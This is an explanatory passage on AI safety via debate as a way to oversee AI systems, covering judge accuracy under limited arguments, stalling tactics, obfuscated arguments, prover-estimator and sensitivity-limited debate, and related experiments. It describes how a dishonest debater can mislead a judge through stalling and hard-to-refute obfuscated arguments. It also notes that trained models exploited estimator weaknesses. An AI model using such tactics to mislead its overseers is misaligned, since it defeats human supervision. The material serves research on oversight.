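Similar charges could protect people who get more messages than they can read. Timothy Van Zandt showed in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004) that a surcharge on messages can leave even most senders better off. Each sender writes to fewer people and chooses them more carefully, so each message is more likely to be read. The surcharge moves the work of screening from readers to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

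Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a deposit for email in 2004. A stranger puts up a small sum, and the recipient reads the message and decides whether to keep the money. A sender whose message is welcome can expect the deposit back, while an advertiser writing to a million people would lose a large sum. The recipient gains by keeping the money, but strangers will soon stop writing to a person who keeps every deposit.

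Bug bounty programmes have had the opposite problem, because they pay outsiders for reporting security flaws but charge nothing to submit a report. One began in 2019 for curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

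Ending the prize removes the financial reason to send junk, but it can deter good reports first, because they take more work. Suppose a careful researcher spends $500 worth of time on a report with a 90% chance of winning a $1,000 bounty, while somebody else spends $5 to have an AI write one with a 2% chance. If the bounty is reduced, the researcher loses money on average once it falls below about $556, but the AI report stays profitable until it falls to $250.

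| Rule | Researcher's expected gain | Junk reporter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 bounty | $400 | $15 |
| Bounty cut to $500 | −$50 | $5 |
| $1,000 bounty and $50 deposit | $395 | −$34 |

Halving the bounty deters the researcher but not people who submit junk reports, while a small deposit does the reverse. Some researchers report flaws for recognition or because they care about the software, so ending payments is less harmful than the table implies.

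Stenberg had considered a refundable fee in 2025. He thought it would considerably slow the flow of junk reports but be hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor its reporting platform had a way to collect the money. A deposit could also lead someone who has found a real flaw not to report it, which would leave every user of the software exposed.

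## How accurate can a judge be who hears only a few arguments?

A judge who hears two arguments about a question with five equally important parts can decide it correctly in 29 of the 32 possible cases, if the rules of debate are well chosen. Accuracy can be far lower when the true answer takes more arguments to establish than the false one. An equal limit on both debaters then favours the false answer, even if neither says anything untrue.

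### Two arguments about five reports

Caps, screening and fees all reduce how much a judge has to read. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out what a judge loses by hearing less. In one example, two debaters dispute which of two television channels is better. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, and each recommends channel A or channel B. The better channel is the one that at least three reports recommend. Both debaters know all five reports, but the judge has read none and has time to hear only two. Debaters can present only reports that favour their own channel and can't misquote them.

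Each of the five reports favors one of two channels, so there are 32 possible combinations, all equally likely. A rule makes a mistake in a combination if the wrong channel wins when both debaters argue as well as they can. If the judge has time for three reports, she can ask debater A for three that favor channel A and rule for that channel if he produces them. If she has time for only two, every rule makes mistakes in some combinations.

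If only debater A speaks and any two favourable reports are enough to win, A wins wrongly in all ten combinations where exactly two reports favour A. Requiring the two reports to come from consecutive days cuts the mistakes to five. The best rule requires either two reports from Monday to Wednesday or both the Thursday and Friday reports. When three reports favour A, at least two of them must fall in the same part of the week, so A never loses wrongly. A wins wrongly only in the four combinations where exactly two reports favour A and both fall in the same part.

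When both debaters present one report at the same time, the best rules make five mistakes on average. One such rule arranges the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and lets B win if B's day is next to A's. Under this rule, the debaters have to guess each other's choice in ten combinations, and in those the wrong side wins half the time.

The judge does best when A presents a report and B then replies with one. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, with weekdays in place of their numbers, is:

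| A opens with | B wins only by replying with | A can win with this opening if these all favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday, Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday, Friday |

This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. A wins wrongly when only Monday and Tuesday favour A, or when only Wednesday and Thursday do. A loses wrongly when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour A, because B has a winning reply to each.

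No rule for this format can make fewer than three mistakes. Each of A's five possible openings wins only if A holds a certain set of days, as in the table's last column. A set of one day would cause five mistakes by itself. Each set of two days causes one, so three such sets already cause three mistakes. Two sets of two days cover at most six of the ten combinations with exactly three reports for A, and the other three openings add at most one each. At least one combination is left over, and it is the third mistake. With fewer sets of two days, even more combinations are left over.

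### Why the opening changes the force of a reply

Say A opens with Monday's report and B replies with Wednesday's. The judge knows that B would have won by showing Tuesday's, so Tuesday's must favour A. That puts A ahead by two to one with two reports unknown, and A is the better channel in three of the four remaining combinations. If B does reply with Tuesday's report, A is the better channel in only one of the five combinations in which good debaters would have shown these two reports. In both cases the judge has good reason to stick to the rule.

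After each opening, B therefore has to answer a question about one or two particular days, and the judge learns from what B can't show. A judge who only counted reports would hear one from each side in 30 of the 32 combinations, and tossing a coin to settle those would produce 15 mistakes on average. A judge who looked only at B's reply would make at least ten mistakes, no better than reading a single report.

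Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, oddly, every best rule contains a pair of reports in which neither is stronger than the other. For example, debater A wins by opening with Monday's report if B replies with Wednesday's, and also by opening with Wednesday's if B replies with Monday's.

People seem to have some intuition for this. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an argument about Tuesday, 69% thought a report on Wednesday more persuasive than one on Thursday. The survey was small, and it doesn't show that people draw these inferences accurately.

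The best rule is also hard to put into words. In a later paper, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein considered rules that distinguish only two groups, which here could be early days (Monday to Wednesday) and late ones. The best such rule for an opening and a reply makes seven mistakes. The best rule for a single speaker needs only the same two groups and makes four mistakes, so a judge limited to simple rules would make fewer mistakes by not hearing the opponent.

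### Bigger questions

Accuracy falls if the question grows while the number of arguments stays small. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet tried rules for a single speaker who may present three aspects out of 21. The best rule they tried divides the aspects into seven groups of three and requires the speaker to present one complete group. They report an error rate of 21%, but a direct count of the combinations gives 27%.

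A judge can do much better if one side has many more good arguments than the other. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which two economists argue over whether higher minimum wages go with higher or lower productivity. One can cite 32 historical cases and the other eight, but the judge doesn't know who has more and can check only four from each, which both can easily supply.

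The judge can solve this by announcing, before the debate, a random selection of four-case sets that will count for more. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can form only 70. If the judge favours about one set in 220, the better-supported economist will have around 160 favoured sets and the other will usually have none. The judge also draws a winner in advance for every pair of favoured sets. With these rules, the judge picks the better-supported economist at least 99.99% of the time if each economist knows which cases the other can cite. If they don't know, the judge can announce a random ranking of all the sets and still be right 99.8% of the time.

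That accuracy comes from the gap between 32 and 8, but many of the cases with 21 aspects are as close as 11 to 10. The method also measures only how many valid examples each side has, so it helps only when the side with more examples is right.

### How many rounds are enough?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied limits on AI debate. In their model, called feature debate, each argument reveals one fact about the world. Each debater first gives an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge is safe. They then take turns for *N* rounds, so the judge hears *N* facts from each. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly after every fact. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

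If the right answer depends on at most *N* facts, *N* rounds are enough for the judge to reach it. A debater can give the right answer and use their own turns to reveal every fact that matters. The opponent can't hide or undo any of those facts, so the judge's belief ends exactly at the right answer, and an opponent who gave a different one loses. Either debater can do this whatever the other does, so neither can gain by giving a wrong answer.

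With *N* + 1 relevant facts, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose each fact is true or false with equal probability, and the question is whether the number of true facts is odd. Until the judge has heard every fact, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so the judge's belief stays at one half. Neither debater can reveal all *N* + 1 facts alone, and either can refuse to reveal the rest. The best answer for both debaters is then "one half", although the right answer is always 0 or 1.

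The error can reach 1, the largest possible. Suppose a statement is true only if *N* + 1 measurements all equal exactly 1, when each could have been any number between 0 and 1. If they all do equal 1, a debater can show the judge *N* of them, but the judge still gives the last one no chance of being exactly 1, and so is certain that a true statement is false.

### When one side needs more turns

In a less extreme example, a bridge is safe only if five parts are all sound. All five are, but the judge starts by giving each an independent 50% chance of being sound. Each debater has three turns. The honest debater shows that three parts are sound, while the opponent says the bridge is unsafe and uses all three turns to state true but irrelevant facts about the paint. The judge still gives each of the other two parts a 50% chance, puts the chance that the bridge is safe at ½ × ½ = ¼, and decides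 for the opponent.

| Parts shown to be sound | Judge's belief that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% |

The judge had time for six facts and needed only five to confirm that the bridge was safe. But three of the six turns belonged to a debater with no reason to help, which left the other debater three turns to present five facts. If a part had been faulty, the opposing debater could have proved the bridge unsafe in just one of their three turns.

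If the debater who says "safe" gets five of the six turns and the other gets one, the judge reaches the right answer in all 32 combinations and reads no more than before. But the judge must know in advance which side needs more turns, and both sides have a reason to ask for them.

The judge in this example also overlooks what the opponent leaves out. An opponent who knew of a faulty part would have mentioned it, so three turns about paint are strong evidence that all the parts are sound. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule depends on inferences like this, whereas Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. If the judge drew this inference, the honest debater could win even with three turns. The inference doesn't help with the odd-or-even question, because a debater on either side would have the same reason to keep quiet.

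### Stalling

A debater can also use up the other side's turns without lying. Suppose the opponent points out, truthfully, that the bridge's steel came from a mill that later admitted faking its test certificates. This sounds decisive, and the honest debater needs three turns to explain that the city retested the steel, that the laboratory was independent, and that the samples came from the right batch. Kovařík and Carey call this kind of tactic stalling.

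Let the honest debater's own case take *K* turns and each objection take *k* turns to answer. With *N* turns in total, the honest debater runs out of room after *m* objections if

*K* + *km* > *N*

If each debater has ten turns, and the honest one needs four to make a case and three to answer each objection, the honest debater can answer two objections but not three. With twenty turns each, the opponent needs six objections to leave one unanswered. A longer debate therefore helps only if the opponent runs out of objections. If the opponent has an objection for every turn, no equal limit is long enough, because answering them all would take at least all of the honest debater's turns and leave none for the case.

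Allowing more replies when there are more objections would fix this, but the judge would have to read them all. The judge could also give less weight to an unexplained objection. In Kovařík and Carey's example, the explanation is as unlikely as the problem, so the judge is right to take each objection seriously until someone answers it. Many real objections have a likely explanation, and a judge who knows this would be harder to stall.

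### Stopping early

On some questions, a judge can stop before the last round without changing the result. One example is a choice between two cars where each advantage counts for the same amount whatever the others are. The weights of such independent arguments add up when measured as logarithms of the odds. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can work out the most that the losing side could still gain, and stop once that is less than the other side's lead.

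For example, suppose the first car leads by eight points after four of ten rounds, and the latest argument for the second car was worth one point. The second car's supporter has six turns left, each worth at most one point, so they can't catch up. The judge can stop there and skip the remaining twelve arguments.

Stopping this way gives the same winner as all ten rounds, but that may still be the wrong car. If the first car has two advantages worth five points each and the second has twenty worth one point each, the second is better by 20 points to 10. With two turns each, the first wins by 10 to 2. The second wins only if each side gets at least eleven turns, so here an equal limit hurts the side with many small reasons.

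The method also fails when arguments depend on each other. In the bridge example, the fifth sound part moves the judge from 50% to certainty, more than any of the first four did. A judge who expected later arguments to be weaker could stop too soon and choose the wrong side.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, the judges decided when to stop. They lost points for every extra turn, so they had reason to end the debate once they expected to learn too little from the next turn to make up for the lost points.

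Kovařík and Carey also found a case where a judge can get close to the right answer after a short debate, without hearing everything. In this case, the first fact can change the answer by at most a half, the second by at most a quarter, the third by at most an eighth and so on, and each turn halves the uncertainty about one fact. They calculated that the judge would be within 0.19 of the right answer after ten rounds and within 0.04 after 28.

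### The advantage of speaking last

The debater who speaks last can raise a point that nobody will answer, so one stalling objection may be enough to change the result. Kovařík and Carey use this as a test. If changing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. For example, if the judge's final belief is 0.3 when the debater arguing for a low answer speaks last, and 0.8 when the other one does, at least one of those beliefs is off by 0.25 or more, whatever the right answer is. Choosing the order at random is fair to the debaters, but it leaves the judge's conclusion partly to chance.

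A debate can pass this test and still fail badly. In the bridge debate, the judge gives "safe" a probability of one quarter, whoever speaks last, because the same facts are missing in either order.

Experiments have found advantages both for speaking first and for speaking second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate subjective questions before an AI judge, and the second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. Without the study's deliberate attempts to bias the judges, the figures were further apart, at 75% and 32%.

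Those human-judged debates were unreliable by Kovařík and Carey's test. People may give too much weight to whatever they hear first, so the debates were not necessarily too short. When both debaters write at the same time, neither gets an extra chance to reply, but the judge still has to read one text first. Carro and colleagues therefore showed the judge each of their simultaneous debates in both orders.

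### Claims about many facts at once

Both models assume that debaters know everything relevant and never lie about a fact the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey defend the second assumption by pointing out that lying doesn't benefit a debater if the opponent can expose the lie and the judge can test and punish it. Their judge can test only one fact per debate, but the threat of that test keeps both debaters honest as long as each would notice the other's lies.

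They also assume a judge who reasons perfectly from the facts. The value of another turn may differ with weaker judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a third turn helped a deliberately weakened AI judge but not a standard one.

Short debates look worst under the assumption that each argument covers only one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein note that their judge would never make a mistake if debater A could name three days that supposedly favour channel A, and B could win only by showing that one of them doesn't. If at least three days favour A, A can name three that B can't refute. Otherwise any list of three contains a false claim, and B can expose it with one report.

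The same change helps the honest debater in the bridge example, who can say in one turn that all five parts are sound. The opponent must then name a faulty part, and the judge checks only that one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original proposal allows broad claims like this, as in the thousand-step calculation. But the opponent has to know which part to name, so this doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, however many turns remain.

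## Would a limit on length stop an argument whose flaw cannot be found?

A limit on length stops an argument with a hidden flaw only if it allows so few steps that someone can check them all, and then it stops long, sound arguments too. It can also make the flaw harder to find, because the debater has to pack more into each line. Recent debate theory instead limits how easily a few false sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. That works well when the conclusion rests on plenty of separate evidence, but when it rests on a chain of steps that must all hold, the rule again becomes a limit on the number of steps.

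### Reading 23 bits of a million-step argument

The original proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei already limits length, since the debaters make short statements "up to a limit" before the judge decides. But a rule can limit only what the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters write as much as they like and measures only the judge's reading. It defines a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect to get the answer right, provided that the debater with the right answer plays well.

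A method called cross-examination lets the judge read very little. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge checks only that step.

The previous section asked whether the number of true facts is odd or even. Suppose there are now 1,048,576 facts (2²⁰). Alice goes through them in order and writes down, after each one, whether the count so far is odd or even. If her final answer is wrong, at least one entry does not follow from the entry before it, and Bob gives its position, which takes 20 bits in binary. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more: the previous entry, the new fact and the disputed entry. For example, Alice loses if the previous entry is "even", the new fact is true and she has written "even" again. The judge has read 23 bits in total,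 whereas the judge had to hear every fact when each turn could reveal only one.

In general, if a calculation has *s* steps and each step combines two values, the judge needs at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit, so a billion steps would take about 33.

The judge can't read much less than this. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places, so a judge who reads 19 bits could reach only about 524,000 places. About half of the million facts could then never affect the verdict, although the answer depends on all of them.

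Cross-examination can also cover the judge's own reasoning. If a debate would otherwise leave the judge with a long calculation, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the amount the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

With perfect debaters, even the written debate can sometimes be short. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million facts through 20 levels that alternate between "both of these must hold" and "either of these will do". Starting from the conclusion, the debaters take turns choosing which branch to follow. After 20 choices they reach a single fact, which the judge checks, so the whole debate takes 21 bits.

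### An opponent who has to find the error

These results assume that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited ability.

A limited Bob can still find the flaw if Alice writes out every step in a form simple enough to check, because he can start at the top and work down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes such a protocol, called doubly-efficient debate. Its steps can include questions of human judgment, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The judge rules on only one step, and the honest debater does little more work than it took to solve the problem.

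An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of data. An explanation that a person could follow might have as many steps as that data has words, so debaters would have to leave most of it out.

A limit on length can help a flaw stay hidden. Suppose Alice's own solution takes 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 lines to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million lines. To save space, she could write only her 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and explain just that one, for a total of 2,000 lines. But Bob has to choose before seeing any explanation, and if he can't tell which step is false, he has to guess. With the full explanation, he could have found the bad line by reading.

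### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered obfuscated arguments while testing debate with human debaters and judges. They had already found rules against several other tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. They found no such rule for obfuscated arguments.

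Both debaters know that such an argument is wrong, but it has too many steps for either of them to find the few bad ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Two debaters argue about whether it is prime. The honest one runs a quick test that shows it isn't, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest one picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but if *X* is well chosen, the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could tell, for any *X*, whether there was a factor below it could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody has published the factors.

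The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who is sure that it contains an error but can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. But they built obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about a ball on a string.

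The honest arguments were long and fragile too. In two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, they had reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument finished, and the largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between near certainty and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, there is only a 29% chance that they all are. A judge who can't tell 96% from 100% on a single claim can't tell a sound argument from one that probably contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so their work doesn't establish how often the tactic would win.

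Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a bridge can carry a 60-tonne lorry. She picks a related question that nobody can settle quickly and that could go either way, such as whether the north pier bears more weight than the south pier. She then makes two claims:

1. The north pier bears more weight.
2. If the north pier bears more weight, the bridge can carry the lorry.

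If the north pier bears more weight, claim 2 is false. If it doesn't, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because in logic an "if" claim is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So exactly one claim is false, and Alice herself doesn't know which. She can defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain question each time. That gives her four claims, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024, with still only one false.

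### Breadth against depth

Suppose the rules let Alice split a claim into at most ten sub-claims, so the judge reads only ten at a time. If she splits every claim into ten, over six levels, there are still a million claims at the bottom. If one of them is false and Bob has to guess which branch to follow at each level, he reaches it with probability (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

The table compares ways of arranging a million bottom claims.

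| Sub-claims in each split | Levels | Sub-claims read in one debate | Chance that Bob's guesses lead to the one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A limit on breadth greatly reduces the reading but doesn't improve the chance of finding the flaw. An opponent who could recognise the false branch at every level would need one debate to find it, while one who has to guess would need about three million for a 95% chance. Training would suffer too, because Alice could lie in about a million debates, on average, before lying lost her one.

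Limiting both breadth and depth improves Bob's odds of finding the flaw. With ten sub-claims per claim and only three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But if the argument needs a million steps, each bottom claim has to cover a thousand of them, and the judge can no longer check it at a glance.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. That can be true because the argument is small, or because only many flaws together would make its conclusion false. A limit on length deals only with size. Later researchers looked for rules that favour arguments in which a few flaws do little harm.

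### An opponent who only estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes prover-estimator debate, a protocol that first appeared in 2025. Bob states how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. When the splitting ends, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was off in the direction she named and loses points if it was off in the other direction.

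The kitchen estimate from the first section shows why this discourages obfuscation. Suppose exactly one of its 400 lines is wrong and neither builder knows which. The rival, in Bob's role, can say that the total is certainly wrong but that each line has a 99.75% chance of being right. The first builder must bet against one of those figures. If he bets that a particular line is more likely to be right than the rival says, he gains 0.0025 points in 399 cases out of 400 and loses 0.9975 in the remaining one. On average he gains nothing unless he knows something about where the error is.

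The proof shows more generally that, for any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, and it takes only moderately more computing than hers. Bob's probabilities must also be consistent from one level to the next. If he gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then gives its sub-claims probabilities that imply 90%, Alice can win points for the inconsistency. The stakes rise at each level, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win them back later.

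Each split in this protocol must have few sub-claims, because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. The proven bound on his computation grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a split. Going from three sub-claims to ten multiplies that part of the bound by about seven million. In practice, the 400 lines would have to be split over several levels.

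The protocol also makes it harder to defend some true claims. Suppose the kitchen estimate is entirely correct and the rival, who is now the one lying, gives the same figures as before. He is completely wrong about the total but only a quarter of a percentage point off on each line, so the honest builder can gain almost nothing by exposing him.

To win reliably, an honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. In the kitchen case, a quarter of a percentage point per line is enough to overturn the total with certainty, so *ρ* is 400. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, because under their rules a sound but unstable argument can't be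 distinguished from a false one.

Their original definition of stability was flawed, and so was the main theorem that relied on it. Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

There is little evidence yet about whether training would produce the behaviour the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in the two roles on reading-comprehension questions, starting from a model with about a billion parameters. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and they don't think the models' size fully explains the failure. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid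 probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

### A limit on sensitivity

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, made stability a rule that Bob can enforce. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the answers combine, for example by majority vote.
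2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the one claim that is left.

Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. He only needs to understand how the argument fits together.

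He uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is the sensitivity. Bob then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a set that would overturn it, so their total weight is at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

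Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a drug are sound and show that it works. If she claims this of 66 papers, she loses her majority only if at least 17 of them are bad. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she claims it of only 50, a single bad paper overturns her conclusion, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

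| Papers that Alice says support her, out of 99 | Bad papers needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check finds a bad paper, if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

For a two-thirds majority among a very large number of papers, Li and colleagues give a sensitivity of 4. Eleven random checks would then expose a false conclusion with more than 95% probability, whether there were 99 papers or 99,000. But with a majority of only 50 papers out of 99, Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

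If a limit on length let Alice cite only four papers, the sensitivity could never be above four, but she would have to leave out nearly all of the evidence. A sensitivity limit of four lets her cite the whole literature as long as two thirds of it supports her.

The kitchen estimate can be easy or hard to check without any change in its length. Suppose it comes to $20,000 and the rival says the true cost is $40,000. If a single line could be $20,000 too low, one error could explain the whole difference, and the sensitivity is 400. But if everyone agrees that no line could be more than $100 too low, at least 200 lines would have to be wrong, and the sensitivity is only 2. The owner could then check lines at random, and each check would have at least an even chance of finding an error if the rival was right.

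### Chains of steps

In a mathematical proof, one false step overturns the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1, and a chain of *n* steps has a sensitivity of *n*. If the limit is ten, Alice can use at most ten steps in each split.

Alice can still present a longer chain by grouping the steps. A proof with 1,000 steps could have three levels, with ten parts in each split, and every split would pass the test. But if one step is false, Bob has to choose the right part three times in a row. His chance of doing so is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, the same as if he had picked one of the 1,000 steps directly. The number of debates needed to expose a false step therefore depends on the length of the whole chain, however Alice groups the steps. If there is time for only a certain number of debates, this limits the number of steps.

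For any type of argument, if the sensitivity is at most *ρ* at each of *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ* in each debate, so catching one takes on the order of *ρᵈ* debates.

| Sensitivity at each level | *ρᵈ* with three levels | *ρᵈ* with six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 50 | 125,000 | 15.6 billion |

With a sensitivity of four and six levels, about 12,300 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching a false claim. That is a lot, and each can end with a question for a person, but it is far fewer than the roughly 941 billion claims at the bottom if every split had 99 sub-claims. Alice can add sub-claims to a split without increasing the number of debates needed, provided the sensitivity stays the same, whereas each extra level multiplies that number by four. Wide, shallow arguments therefore need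 the fewest debates to check under this rule, but a cap on breadth would forbid them.

An honest Alice never loses under these rules if she can find a suitable way to split her claim and answer every sub-claim correctly, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so training would have to keep adapting him to her. The new protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately, while that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

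### Why better rules would not help

Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask the judge questions. This holds even for a checker that sees the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers. If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every level, there is always some set of changes to the bottom answers that overturns the conclusion but that a checker asking *m* questions has at most an *m*/*ρᵈ* chance of hitting. If the checker asks about none of the changed answers, it cannot tell the true argument from the false one.

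To be right 90% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.8 × *ρᵈ* questions. This is about 3,300 questions when the sensitivity is four and there are six levels, and 800 for a chain of 1,000 steps. The result assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. It applies to each particular argument, so avoiding a few unusually difficult cases doesn't remove the requirement.

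A better protocol would have to use other information, perhaps Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how the judge reaches answers. Computer scientists have found much stronger methods for problems where they can look inside the calculation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a program.

The same obstacle appears when there is no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single AI system proves its answer to a checker, who tests a few of the human judgments that the answer relies on. If changing 1% of those judgments would not change the answer, the paper's most efficient methods need about a hundred tests, up to a constant factor, however many judgments there are. If the answer depends on every judgment, the checker may have to test them all.

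Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that many tasks could tolerate more errors if several people answered each question and the majority decided. That would protect against a careless judge, but it wouldn't make a long chain of steps reliable. With 1,000 steps and five people per step, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still overturn the conclusion if they concern the same step. The sensitivity is then about 1,667, higher than with one person per step.

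### Sound arguments that the limit rejects

A sensitivity limit can't distinguish an obfuscated argument from a sound one that depends on every step, so it rejects both if they are long enough. It would reject a correct proof of 10,000 steps, or a correct argument that a program is safe if a mistake in any one line would make the program unsafe.

Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that people should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and could be overturned by a single error. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of individual steps, and Alice presents a sound argument with 100 steps. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one step. If Bob is dishonest and can predict which one, he only has to point to it. Alice could concede that step and still win if a comfortable majority of the evidence supported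 her, but not if her argument is a chain that needs every step.

This defence doesn't apply to steps that a computer can check exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in the proof-checking language Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the less precise ones. They hope the questions that matter will be of one kind or the other.

Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful, and thought many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. A hospital's evacuation plan, for example, may work only if twenty judgments are all correct, and no proof checker can tell whether the night staff will hear the alarm. The hospital could install a second alarm so that less depends on that judgment, but that would change the plan as well as the argument for it.

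## What happens in practice when debates are kept short?

In most experiments that compared short debates with longer ones, extra exchanges barely changed the judge's accuracy, and in some they lowered it. Word limits have mattered more, because many AI judges favour longer arguments and a debater with no limit can win on length alone. But few experiments changed only the limit, and most used questions where a capable opponent could find the flaw in an argument.

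### Talking faster

Competitive debaters have long worked under time limits. In American policy debate, two teams of two argue for and against a change in government policy. In the usual high-school version, each debater gives one eight-minute speech and one five-minute speech. By convention, the judge treats an unanswered argument as conceded, even if it was weak.

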